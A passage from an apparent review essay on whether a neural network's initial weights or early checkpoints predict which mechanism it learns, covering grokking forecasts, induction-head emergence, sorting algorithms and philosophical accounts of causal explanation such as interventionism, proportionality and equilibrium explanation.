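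The effect was less uniform on handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. Transformers improved from 11.9% to 89.6%, close to the 94.9% of the image networks, but recurrent networks reached only 26%. The learned initial weights also failed on tasks that differed from those used to find them. After meta-learning on modular arithmetic with moduli up to 20, every architecture made very large errors with moduli from 21 to 40.

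Bencomo and colleagues conclude that initial weights can override architecture in some settings. However, their method also learned a separate step size for each weight, so the initial weights do not account for the whole effect. Like the mask of a winning ticket, these weights also came from a long search that used training data. The result shows that initial weights can strongly favour certain solutions, but an ordinary random draw involves no such search and may not favour any solution as clearly.

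### Does scale explain the ordinary seeds?

In sorting, the initial scale of the layers clearly affects whether a network becomes two-stage. But scale can't explain why 26 of the 100 baseline networks became two-stage and the rest did not, because all 100 used a scale of 0.01 for both layers.

The standard deviation of the actual weights differs slightly from that figure because they are a random sample, so layer 2 could have started slightly larger by chance in those 26 networks. But a standard attention layer with 64 coordinates has about 16,000 weights (4 × 64 × 64), so the standard deviations of two such layers would typically differ by only about 0.8%. The deliberate changes of 20% and 30% were 25 to 40 times as large.

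If the odds changed evenly between the settings in the table, a typical chance difference in favour of layer 2 would raise the probability of a two-stage network from 26% to only about 28%. Overall scale therefore can't account for the split unless the odds change much more steeply when the layers are almost equal.

The split could still depend on something related to scale. Some part of each layer's initial weights may already make it attend slightly more to the next larger number. This tendency would involve fewer weights than the whole layer, so its strength would vary more between seeds, and scaling up the layer's weights would also strengthen it. If the layers compete on this strength, deliberate scaling and random variation between seeds would affect the split in the same way. The strength couldn't vary enormously between seeds, though, because a 30% increase in scale was enough to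 make every network two-stage.

Researchers could test the simple version by measuring the difference in scale between the layers for each ordinary seed and checking whether it predicts the algorithm better than the base rate of 74%. They could also rescale every layer to exactly 0.01 before training. If about 26% of the networks still became two-stage, chance differences in scale would not be the reason. To test the more specific version, they would have to define the initial strength in advance, use it to predict the results for new seeds, and then change it in individual networks without changing the overall scale. If the algorithm switched in the networks where they predicted it would, the initial strength would both affect which algorithm a network learns and explain the results of the ordinary runs.

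Gatmiry and colleagues ran none of these tests. They report the share of two-stage networks at each setting, but not whether anything about an individual seed's initial weights predicted its result. The first test would require no new training runs, because the seeds of the 100 baseline networks are enough to regenerate their initial weights.

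## Whether early checkpoints forecast single runs

Researchers can also try to predict a run's outcome from early training instead of the initial weights. After a few thousand steps, a network has a loss curve, a history of weight changes and perhaps some partly formed internal structure, any of which might indicate how the run will end. These signs can predict when a network will acquire an ability, in one case very accurately, but researchers have barely tested whether they can predict which of several mechanisms it will learn.

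### Early signs of grokking

Grokking was a natural place to look for such signs because the usual training curves don't show whether or when a network that has memorized its training examples will generalize. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on arithmetic tasks such as addition modulo 97, using many combinations of learning rate (the step size) and weight decay. One network memorized its training examples by step 300 but took about 7,000 steps to generalize.

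One study found that the training loss of networks that later generalized tended to oscillate early on. It measured these oscillations by removing the slow trend from the first 400 steps of the loss curve and calculating the energy of what remained, which depends on the squared size of the oscillations. Across settings, this energy followed a pattern similar to that of accuracy after 10,000 steps. The loss may oscillate because the network is moving along a narrow valley in the loss, bouncing between its steep sides while it makes slow progress along the floor.

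The evidence is the resemblance between the two patterns, not a count of right and wrong predictions. Large learning rates could also increase the oscillations without leading to grokking. The comparison is between settings, so it may help someone choose a learning rate, but it doesn't show that oscillations can distinguish between two seeds at the same setting.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained 40 networks with different seeds to add modulo 113 and recorded 14 simple statistics at each checkpoint, such as the average size of the weights. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each run moves between a few unobserved states with fixed probabilities, and that each state has its own typical statistics. All the runs started in state 1 and reached a low loss in state 3. The fastest runs went there directly, while slower ones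 took a detour through one or two other states. The overall size of the weights fell by about 1.7 standard deviations on the direct route, compared with 0.6 or 2.1 on the detours.

The share of time that a run spent in each state accounted for 97.7% of the variation in when the networks generalized. Hu and colleagues point out that this is not a forecast. The shares come from the complete run, and a network that generalizes late will have spent longer in the states that come before generalization. A forecast could use only the first fork and predict a late finish as soon as a run enters a detour. But the forks depended on the architecture and training settings. With layer normalization and smaller batches, the networks learned about 30 times faster and all took the same route.

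### Curvature as a warning

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) uses a different signal, which measures how much the order of two training steps affects the resulting weights. Suppose a network has a single weight, currently at 0. The loss on batch A is lowest when the weight is 1, the loss on batch B is lowest when it is 3, and each step moves the weight a tenth of the way to the current batch's best value. A step on A followed by one on B takes the weight to 0.1 and then to 0.39. The opposite order takes it to 0.3 and then to 0.37, a difference of 0.02 in the final weight. If each batch's loss had the same slope at every value of the weight, the order would make no difference.

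Xu's measure, the commutator defect, divides this distance by the sizes of the two steps:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖s_A‖ · ‖s_B‖),

where θ_AB is the list of weights after a step on A and then one on B, θ_BA is the result of the opposite order, and s_A and s_B are the steps that each batch would produce from the starting point. In the example, D is 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.3), or about 0.67. A large value means that the slopes change quickly from place to place, so the loss surface is strongly curved.

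Xu tested the signal on transformers trained either to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions or to track how deeply parentheses were nested. The alarm went off when D exceeded both ten times its initial level and a fixed minimum. This happened before grokking in 11 of the 12 command-translation runs that grokked and in all 15 of the parentheses runs that did. At slow learning rates, the alarm went off when only 3% to 10% of the time to grokking had passed.

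Such a long warning doesn't necessarily give a precise date. For the command task, Xu fitted the formula

lead = 0.149 · t^1.18,

where t is the step at which the network groks. According to this formula, the alarm comes at about step 2,200 if the network groks at step 10,000, and at about step 2,300 if it groks at step 20,000. An alarm at that point would therefore leave the date uncertain by a factor of two. The formula also breaks down for slow runs. If t is more than about 39,000, it gives a lead longer than t itself, and the slowest run took about 115,000 steps.

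The formula fits the data closely, but most of the variation comes from the learning rates, which differed by a factor of up to 100. Xu used at most three seeds per learning rate, too few to show whether the alarm can rank runs with the same settings. Xu also altered training so that the order of steps mattered more. This made networks grok sooner on both tasks, but a similar change had no effect in an earlier experiment on modular arithmetic.

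### How to score a forecast

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe objects that studies of early signs don't score them as forecasts. Scoring requires a precise definition of the event, such as the first check at which an ability exceeds a fixed level. Howe first tried defining the event as reaching half of a run's maximum, but a single outlier late in one run changed that maximum and made the definition unreliable.

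A forecaster may raise one alarm per run, using only what has happened so far. The lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the event. A false alarm is an alarm in a run where the event never happens, so measuring the false-alarm rate requires runs without the event.

A forecast should also give an interval, such as "between steps 6,000 and 6,300". The interval's coverage is the share of new runs in which the event falls inside it. A 90% interval should have coverage of about 90%. A wide enough interval would cover every run, so the width matters too.

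Howe applied these rules to the 30 small transformers that learned to copy. They trained on an artificial language in which earlier passages recur at varying distances. Copying requires a first-layer previous-token head, which records the preceding token, and a second-layer induction head.

The alarm went off when a first-layer head reached a score of 0.10 for attending to the preceding token. The event occurred when repetition reduced the loss by at least 2 nats in two consecutive checks. A reduction of 2 nats makes the correct token about 7.4 times as probable. The rank correlation between the two times, which compares only the order of the runs, was 0.977. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the event, or about 15% of the time to the event.

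A rule based on training loss achieved the same rank correlation, using a threshold that Howe chose in hindsight to give it the best chance. But the rule's median lead was only 50 steps, and in some runs the alarm came after the event, so it was detecting the change as it happened. Rank correlation alone would not have distinguished the two rules. The gradual improvement in copying before the sudden jump did not predict when the jump would occur (correlation −0.03).

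Howe used 15 of the seeds to set the width of the intervals and the other 15 to test them. The intervals were typically 300 steps wide, while the events in all 30 runs covered a range of 1,750 steps. Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to new networks that had played no part in its design:

| New runs | Intervals that contained the event |
|---|---|
| Other seeds, same recipe | 15 of 15 |
| Wider networks, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 |
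| A new artificial language | 9 of 10 |

### Runs in which the ability cannot appear

To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 networks that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on text without repetitions, and five had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. However, this was an easy test because the next token in the training language depended only on the current one, so attending to the preceding token was useless unless the text repeated itself.

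Howe therefore designed a language in which the preceding token also helped to predict the next one, and again trained ten networks that could not develop induction. All ten still developed a previous-token head, between steps 650 and 4,400, so the head falsely signalled induction in every run. The head is a reliable sign of induction only if it does not also help the network predict tokens in another way.

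A combined rule, which Howe had fixed beforehand, raised the alarm only when a network had both a previous-token head and some improvement in copying at the same check. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked networks. In ten networks that could learn to copy, the alarms came in the same order as the networks learned to copy, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Across all the experiments, the rule appropriate to each gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, though with that many runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

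Howe's 466 grokking runs show that a promising signal can fail. In image classifiers, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, but it failed when Howe altered training in ways that broke the usual connection between the size of the weights and the time of generalization. Another signal appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but new runs showed that it mainly detected Howe's interventions. On algorithmic tasks, no forecaster kept false alarms below 5%, because some networks that never generalized showed stronger signs of progress than those that were about to generalize.

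### How the recipe sets the pace

The lead of 975 steps also depends on the learning rate and batch size. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between the head's appearance and the ability's became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size had a similar effect. But the ratio between the two times changed little. Over 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the event, so multiplying the alarm time by 1.19 gives an estimate of when the event will occur. Howe then fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time and tested it on five networks with a new learning rate, and the event fell within the interval in all five.

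This rule works for more recipes but is less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 gives an interval from about 6,100 to 7,500, almost as wide as the whole range of the original 30 runs. Howe has no established explanation for the ratio.

The pace can also be predicted before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of updates before induction heads begin to form is approximately

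U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where B is the number of texts in each batch and C is the length of each text in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. Doubling the batch to 32 texts reduces this to about 2,200. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, the predicted and observed amounts of training text had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

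This formula predicts the same timing for all 30 of Howe's networks because they share a training recipe. Aoyama and colleagues trained three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and text length and found little variation between seeds. The recipe seems to determine most of the timing, and the previous-token head predicts the small part that varies with the seed.

Howe also examined language models with public checkpoints. Five Pythia models of different sizes, trained with the same batch size and text length, acquired the copying ability at the same checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens. One checkpoint earlier, they already had a previous-token head but could hardly copy. The head also appeared before the copying ability in two generations of OLMo models. But both families have only one run per recipe, so they can't show whether the head predicts differences between seeds.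 The ten-seed models of van der Wal and colleagues could show this if their checkpoints are close enough together around the time copying appears.

### When a mechanism appears and which one wins

All 30 of Howe's networks learned the same mechanism, so the only thing left to predict was when each would learn it. Predicting which mechanism a network will learn is a different problem. A previous-token head is a sign that a network is building an induction circuit, but it can't be used to predict which of two sorting algorithms a network will learn.

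Most other early forecasts also predict something other than the mechanism. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) covers final accuracy, whether a run will be in the better half of its group, and whether training will break down. Dodge and colleagues' method of stopping weak runs early also predicts scores. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (2026) comes closer, because it uses measurements on familiar data to predict worse performance on unfamiliar data in a task with a misleading shortcut. Averaging recent measurements made the predictions much better. But a fall in performance doesn't identify which mechanism a network will learn.

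No published study appears to have used early checkpoints to forecast which of several algorithms each run would learn, and then tested the forecast on new seeds. Gatmiry and colleagues listed this as an open question in October 2026. The nearest attempt is Ding and colleagues' classifier for frequencies in modular addition, which used a measurement from the fourth training step but may be no better than the base rate. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a network would follow, but from the attention patterns of fully trained networks. Yang and Park found that checkpoints from partway through pretraining largely determined later accuracy, which is a score rather than a mechanism.

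Early checkpoints can be hard to forecast from because runs can behave alike for a long time before they diverge. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports experiments in which a shortcut gave the right answer for most training examples. With 30 seeds for each type of two-layer network, all the runs first learned the shortcut and failed on nearly every example that contradicted it. Later, 16 of the 30 networks with one attention head per layer and 23 of the 30 with two learned to handle these examples too. The change began after a few hundred epochs in some runs and after more than 10,000 in others. The single-head networks would be a good test for a forecaster, because always predicting the more common outcome would be right only 53% of the time.

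Early behaviour can even suggest the wrong outcome. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), networks learned to turn statements into questions. When their accuracy on familiar sentences stopped improving, they averaged under 40% on unfamiliar ones, but much longer training raised this to almost 90%. Some of Li and colleagues' one-layer networks eventually judged strings of parentheses by counting, but first went through periods when they seemed to judge unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone. Some of Qin and colleagues' networks kept switching between rules, so no single checkpoint could represent the whole run.

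Internal measurements can mislead in the same way. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured the effective rank of the embedding (roughly the number of independent directions it uses) in modular arithmetic networks. At the time of grokking, networks trained under two slightly different limits on the size of their weights had ranks of about 46 and 48. After much longer training, the first was still at about 42, while the second had fallen to 12. The first had generalized only partly, but the ranks at the time of grokking did not predict this later difference in rank.

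Sorting would again be a good task for a direct test. Gatmiry and colleagues' networks reach perfect accuracy early in their 60,000 training steps. Researchers could switch off the second attention layer at every checkpoint to find when each network's type stops changing. A prediction would have to come before that point to count as a forecast. After it, the prediction would only identify a mechanism the network had already learned, as the loss rule did for copying.

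It would also have to beat the base rate of 74%. In a test on 100 new networks, 83 correct predictions would be about two standard deviations above that rate. Branching experiments could measure the highest possible accuracy at each checkpoint. If 80% of the copies of a checkpoint became single-stage and the rest two-stage, depending on the data they saw afterwards, no prediction based on that checkpoint could be right for more than 80% of them.

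### Forecasting parts and functions

Researchers can correctly predict that a model will acquire an ability but be wrong about which parts will be responsible. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu examined every attention head in three language models at up to ten checkpoints each. A head counted as an induction head if it attended at least 50 times as strongly to the token it should copy as to other tokens on average.

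In each of the three models, the first set of induction heads to appear had an overlap of only 0.29 to 0.33 with the final set. Overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so two sets of four heads that share two have an overlap of 2/6, or 0.33. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads initially gave the right token 165 and 156 times as much attention, but these ratios later fell to 3 and 1. In Pythia, a head that was not in the first set eventually reached a ratio of 113. In OLMo, no early head dropped out, and the overlap was low because others joined later.

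Even so, about two-thirds of the final heads had already qualified within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. An early checkpoint is therefore useful for finding heads that will matter later, but it may also pick out heads that won't last and will miss others. All three models kept their induction ability, but a forecast that the early heads would remain the whole circuit would have been wrong for each of them.

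Xu also found an early sign of induction in individual heads. In every head examined that was an induction head at the end of training, the output became more varied before the induction pattern reached the threshold for counting it, or at the same checkpoint. In Pythia's strongest induction head, this happened after about 0.5 billion tokens, while the pattern reached the threshold only at 6.3 billion. But the output also became more varied in heads that later lost the pattern, so this sign doesn't predict which heads will keep it.

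A head that loses the pattern may still be part of the mechanism. In the final Pythia model, switching off the three heads that had lost it did not reduce accuracy on a copying test. In OLMoE, switching off the head whose ratio had fallen from 156 to 1 reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, a large share of a total of only 4% to 5%. This head now attended to earlier occurrences of the current token, which is another step in induction. A forecast about a part therefore has to specify both its role and the time. Each model was trained only once, so it is unclear whether the same heads would change roles with another seed.

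Smaller networks allow a more direct test of whether one can predict which head will become strongest. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a transformer with eight heads in its second layer. They then retrained it from the same initial weights once for each of those heads, with the other seven turned off. The head that learned fastest on its own was the first to emerge in the full network, and it became the strongest. But the second head to emerge was the third slowest on its own. Singh and colleagues suggest that it may have learned sooner in the full network because the first head was already there.

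Speed alone therefore identified the winner but not the order of the others. This was only one network, and a random guess would have had a one in eight chance of picking the winner. The method also required eight additional training runs to predict the outcome of a single run.

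## Whether a good predictor is also an explanation

A previous-token head helps predict when a network will learn to copy, and a frequency's initial signal helps predict whether that frequency will survive, but neither necessarily explains the outcome. A falling barometer, for example, predicts a storm, but both result from a drop in air pressure. Philosophers of science have proposed several ways to tell causes from signs, and good explanations from poor ones.

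### Causes as things one could change

According to the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, known as interventionism, X is a cause of Y if an intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, in at least some circumstances. An intervention is a change to X that affects Y only through X. Moving a barometer's needle by hand does not change the weather, so the needle's position is not a cause of storms. Pounding an almond into paste changes its colour, but it is not an intervention on the colour, because it also changes almost everything else about the almond.

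Changing the seed replaces every random draw at once, so a different outcome shows that some draw mattered but not which one. Ding and colleagues made a much more precise change by strengthening one frequency in the initial embedding and leaving the others alone. That frequency survived better, which must have been because of its greater strength, or possibly because of the slight increase in the embedding's overall size.

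Even without an intervention, a prediction from initial weights is better evidence of a cause than a prediction from a checkpoint. A random number generator sets the initial weights, much as a coin toss assigns patients to treatments in a medical trial. Nothing in training can influence the draw, so no third factor can cause both the initial weights and the mechanism. If a property of the initial weights reliably predicts the results of new seeds, that property or one that tends to accompany it must affect the outcome. A property of a checkpoint could predict the outcome without affecting it, because a run that learns quickly overall could develop both an early sign and the final ability sooner.

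Researchers can sometimes intervene on the early sign. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an experiment on language models that suddenly developed an internal structure for syntax and then improved at grammar. The experimenters changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it had caused the improvement.

### No more detail than the effect needs

Suppose a pigeon called Sophie pecks at red targets and nothing else. When shown a scarlet target, she pecks. The better explanation is that the target was red, not that it was scarlet, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red too. Woodward discusses this example, which comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in *Proportionality* (2021).

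In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo divides the idea into two conditions. A cause should be required for its effect, meaning that nothing less would have produced it, and it should be enough, meaning that nothing more was needed.

The full list of initial weights is like "scarlet" because it is more specific than the explanation needs to be. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose 5 frequencies out of 56, so 22 yes-or-no choices are enough to specify a set. Nanda and colleagues' network has more than 200,000 weights, so a vast number of starting points must lead to the same five frequencies. But these starting points may have nothing else in common, in which case there would be no broader property, like "red", to explain the result.

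Describing a two-stage sorter's initial weights as "weights that lead to two-stage sorting" includes no unnecessary detail, but it explains nothing. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, raises a similar objection to interventionism, arguing that it can favour explanations so general that they are almost empty. For neural networks, a practical remedy is to accept only properties that researchers can measure without training the network.

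Another difficulty is that a frequency's initial signal only changes its odds of survival, whereas the pigeon either pecks or doesn't. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* points out that Woodward says much less about systems that are not deterministic. Including the other layers' initial weights might improve the forecast but would lengthen the explanation, and the pigeon example gives no guidance on when to stop adding detail. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward describes proportionality as the degree to which a causal claim represents the full range of relevant dependencies. By that standard, the initial signal is a good but incomplete explanation.

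### Dials and switches

Woodward calls a cause specific if many different values of it lead to many different outcomes. A radio's tuning dial is specific in this sense because each position can bring in a different station, whereas the power switch only determines whether we hear anything.

*Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) applies this idea to biology. A single protein can trigger the growth of an entire body part, but biologists say it only "permits" the growth and does not "instruct" it.

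A previous-token head is mostly a permissive cause of induction. It supplies information that an induction head needs, but many heads could use that information. It does restrict where the induction head can form, because induction heads use the output of previous-token heads and so have to be in a later layer (*Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, 2026). In Singh and colleagues' network, all eight heads of the second layer would still be candidates.

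The table applies the three ideas to five possible explanations of what a network learns:

| Candidate | Does changing it change the outcome? | Does it have the right amount of detail? | Is it a dial or a switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed number | Yes, but only by replacing all the random draws | No, it is an arbitrary label | A dial whose positions follow no pattern |
| Full initial weights | Yes | No, many different sets give the same mechanism | A dial with too many positions to use |
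| A frequency's initial signal | Yes, a very strong signal makes survival almost certain | Nearly, but it omits other influences | A dial, if one can adjust the signal of every frequency |
| Relative scale of two layers | Yes, it can make all or none of the sorters two-stage | Yes for comparing settings, but it can't distinguish seeds at one setting | A switch |
| Early previous-token head | Probably, since induction needs its output | Not quite, since some networks develop the head without induction | Mostly a switch |

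A dial is not always better than a switch. When there are only two sorting algorithms to explain, a switch is all one needs.

### Screening off

Checkpoints have a built-in advantage over initial weights as predictors. Let S be the complete state of training at some step, which includes the weights, the averages that the optimizer stores and the position in the learning-rate schedule. Let D be the data and any other random draws still to come. Each training step uses only the current state and the next batch, so the initial weights θ₀ can affect the final mechanism M only through S:

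P(M | S, D, θ₀) = P(M | S, D).

Anyone who knows S and D learns nothing more about the result from the initial weights. Statisticians say that S and D screen off the initial weights from the result.

This applies only to the complete state. The score of one attention head at step 5,000 is a very short summary of that state, so the initial weights might still add information. Researchers could test this by comparing two forecasts for new seeds, one from the head's score alone and one that also uses a property of the initial weights. If the second forecast is more accurate, the score does not screen off that property.

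Screening off does not make the checkpoint a better explanation. If it did, a checkpoint from step 2,000 would explain the network's mechanism better than one from step 1,000, and the state just before the last step would explain it best. But the network already has almost the same mechanism by then, so citing that state does little to explain why the network learned it.

Yablo discusses a similar argument by Bertrand Russell. A cause can produce a later effect only through some event in between, and given that event, it makes no difference whether the original cause occurred. So if being screened off disqualified a cause, nothing could cause anything later than itself. Russell used the argument against the notion of cause, but Yablo thinks it only shows that requiring a cause not to be screened off is too strict. Yablo's rule is that a cause must not be screened off by a part of itself,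 as scarlet is by red. A later checkpoint is not a part of the initial weights, so under this rule it does not disqualify them as a cause.

A rough calculation by Yablo shows how few causes would pass the stricter test. Suppose a candidate has to screen off every rival without being screened off by any of them, and that each of these is as likely as not for any given rival. The candidate then has a 1 in 4 chance against each rival. The probability that all n candidates fail is

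(1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ,

which is 56% for two candidates and 98% for five.

A checkpoint comes later in the same causal chain as the initial weights. It can explain something that the initial weights do not if the data order before the checkpoint changed the outcome. In ResNet-20, for example, the initial weights did not determine the final region, but the state at step 2,000 did. The relationship between that state and the outcome is also more stable in Woodward's sense, because it holds for many orders of the remaining data.

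But a complete explanation would have to trace how the initial weights and the first batches of data led to the network's state at step 2,000.

### Many starts, one end

Some outcomes can be explained without such a history. A cup of coffee that has stood in an office for hours is at room temperature, however hot it was originally. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* uses this as an everyday example of an equilibrium explanation, which shows that many different starting points lead to the same end.

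Sober's *Equilibrium explanation* (1983) discusses Ronald Fisher's explanation of why there are about as many men as women. Suppose a population has more females than males. Every child has one mother and one father, so the average male has more children than the average female. Parents with an inherited tendency to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and this tendency will spread until the numbers are equal. If there are more males, a tendency to have daughters spreads instead. We can therefore explain today's ratio without knowing what it was in the year 1000.

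Sober distinguishes between global equilibria, which a system reaches from any starting point, and local ones, which it reaches only from some. Pendergraft, in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*, describes this distinction as a continuum. The more local an equilibrium is, the more information about the starting point an explanation has to include. Even a global equilibrium can have exceptions, called absorbing states, which a system can't leave. Examples are a population without males and Memana's silent neuron, which no training example can change.

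The four views of training disagree partly about where a network's mechanism belongs on this continuum. All five of Nanda and colleagues' networks learned the circle algorithm, so explaining why they learned it may require no information about the initial weights. Explaining why one network used frequency 14 and another used frequency 40 does require some information about them, perhaps the initial signals. On the most pessimistic view, it requires all the initial weights and the data order.

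Sober argues that equilibrium explanations are not causal, because they do not describe how the event actually came about. Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, replies that there is a cause, but it is less specific than the one Sober looks for. The exact sex ratio in the year 1000 is too detailed to be the cause of today's ratio. The cause is that the ratio was never so extreme that one sex was missing. Fisher's argument explains why this was enough, much as the presence of oxygen explains why striking a match was enough to light it.

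By the same reasoning, the network might have learned the circle algorithm because its initial weights were not among the rare exceptions. A theory of the recipe would then explain why any other initial weights were good enough. Pendergraft also defends a causal reading but agrees with Sober that more causal detail does not always improve an explanation.

### Replaying evolution

Some outcomes depend on history. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould predicted that if the "tape" of life were rewound and played again, evolution would take a radically different path. The philosopher John Beatty distinguished two claims in Gould's idea of contingency, that the same starting point can lead to different ends and that the end depends on which particular states came before it. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* makes the same distinction.

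A neural network can show either kind of contingency. One is that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, as when copies of one checkpoint learn different algorithms when they see different data orders. The other is that the outcome depends on the earlier state, as when copies of one checkpoint usually become two-stage sorters while copies of another usually become single-stage sorters.

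The best-known replay experiment used bacteria. Blount (2011) explains in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* that biologists had long debated contingency but had rarely tested it directly. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of *E. coli* in a liquid containing a little glucose, which they could eat, and citrate, which they normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, or 15 years, one population had evolved the ability to use the citrate. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that it was still the only one after 30 years.

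There were two possible explanations. The population might have had an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or an ordinary mutation that worked only because of earlier ones. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that later mutations can depend on earlier ones only if a mutation's effect varies with the mutations that came before it.

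Lenski's group had frozen samples of the bacteria throughout the experiment. Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) revived samples from different generations and let them evolve again. If the mutation was simply rare, samples of all ages should have been equally likely to produce new citrate users. If it depended on earlier mutations, later samples should have produced more of them.

The researchers found no new citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among another 9 trillion cells from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced 17 new citrate users in three experiments with about 3,200 cultures in total. Blount, Borland and Lenski concluded that by about generation 20,000, some mutation had made citrate use more likely to evolve. But almost all the cultures from later samples also failed to evolve it, so the earlier history made citrate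 use more likely but did not guarantee it.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question whether the result is evidence of contingency. Their group had obtained citrate-using bacteria within 100 generations by selecting directly for this ability. Both findings can be correct, because citrate use may depend on chance events in a population's history under Lenski's conditions but not under conditions that strongly favour it. Similarly, two-stage sorting depends on the seed under one training recipe but appears every time under another.

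A checkpoint corresponds to a frozen sample, and a branching experiment to a replay. Suppose 30% of the copies of a sorting network branched at step 500 became two-stage, compared with 95% of those branched at step 1,000. Researchers could then look between those steps for the change responsible.

### How a mechanism arose and how it works

"Why does this network sort in two stages?" can be asking how the network works now or how it came to work that way. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient) that researchers pay too little attention to the second question, and compares them to people who try to understand animals without considering evolution. A feature of a trained network may be left over from an earlier stage of training and no longer useful, like the human tailbone.

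In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives the example of neurons in some image networks that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Networks perform better when researchers prevent these neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look essential. Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, describe them as a remnant of early training.

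Another example is the two clusters of BERT models that Juneja and colleagues found. Saphra, who worked on that study, explains in The Gradient that the trained models alone could not rule out a simpler explanation, that one cluster consisted of slow runs that would have joined the other with more training. The team therefore also examined earlier checkpoints to confirm that models could become trapped in either cluster.

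Saphra also doubts that experiments on a finished network are enough. If switching off a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron may help process French, or it may just interact strongly with the parts that do. If a structure and an ability appear together during training, they are more likely to be linked.

However, we can sometimes explain how a network works without knowing its history. Gatmiry and colleagues identified the two sorting algorithms by switching off and redirecting attention in trained networks, without tracing how either algorithm developed. They also mention transformers that researchers have designed by hand to sort, which have a mechanism we can study but no training history. And if two training runs ended with identical weights, the networks would work in the same way even if their training had differed.

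A network's training history can also mislead us about its mechanism. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examined how Pythia language models make verbs agree with their subjects. In six of ten seeds of the 410-million-weight model, the attention head that mattered most changed during training, so finding the most important head early on would not have identified the later one. In one of the two runs with training setbacks, the setback disrupted the mechanism but not the model's ability to make verbs agree, so a record of its behaviour alone would not have shown the change.

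Saphra accepts part of this reply. In an essay in The Gradient, Saphra writes that researchers can make simple claims from a trained network alone, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, and that causal claims require interventions, not just observations of training.

Training history may be most useful when several explanations fit the trained network well. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits could each reproduce a network's behaviour without error, and several algorithms could match its internal workings. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network. If only one of the proposed circuits formed when the ability appeared, that would be a reason to prefer it.

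### Predictors found by searching

Having many possible explanations is also a problem when looking for a predictor in the initial weights. Suppose researchers train 20 sorting networks, find that ten are single-stage and ten are two-stage, and rank all 20 by the initial value of one weight. The ten two-stage networks can fall in 184,756 different combinations of places in the ranking, and only two of these put them all at the top or all at the bottom. A weight with no influence on the outcome would therefore separate the two types perfectly about once in 92,000 times.

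That is weak evidence, because a network with 200,000 weights would contain about two such weights by chance. If the researchers also tried the product of every pair of weights, they could expect more than 200,000 perfect predictors by chance.

Besides testing on new seeds, researchers can use theory to narrow the search, for example to the 29 frequencies of addition modulo 59. If they tested only 29 quantities on 20 networks, the expected number that predicted perfectly by chance would be 0.0003.

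*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) recommends preregistration, publishing a hypothesis and a plan for testing it before running the experiment. It also distinguishes narrow explanations, invented to fit a single phenomenon, from broad theories that apply elsewhere. A predictor can pass every test on new seeds and still be narrow. For example, a formula that works only for one network size and one task would be less valuable than He and colleagues' growth equations, which extend from clock arithmetic to other groups.

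Biderman and colleagues describe a case in which researchers predicted in advance that language models would be more likely to memorize texts they saw late in training. The first experiments found that the order made no difference, but later ones with better methods confirmed the prediction. A negative result may therefore be due to a weak test. But improving the methods until they give the expected answer can become a search for a method that confirms the prediction, so the improved test also needs new data.
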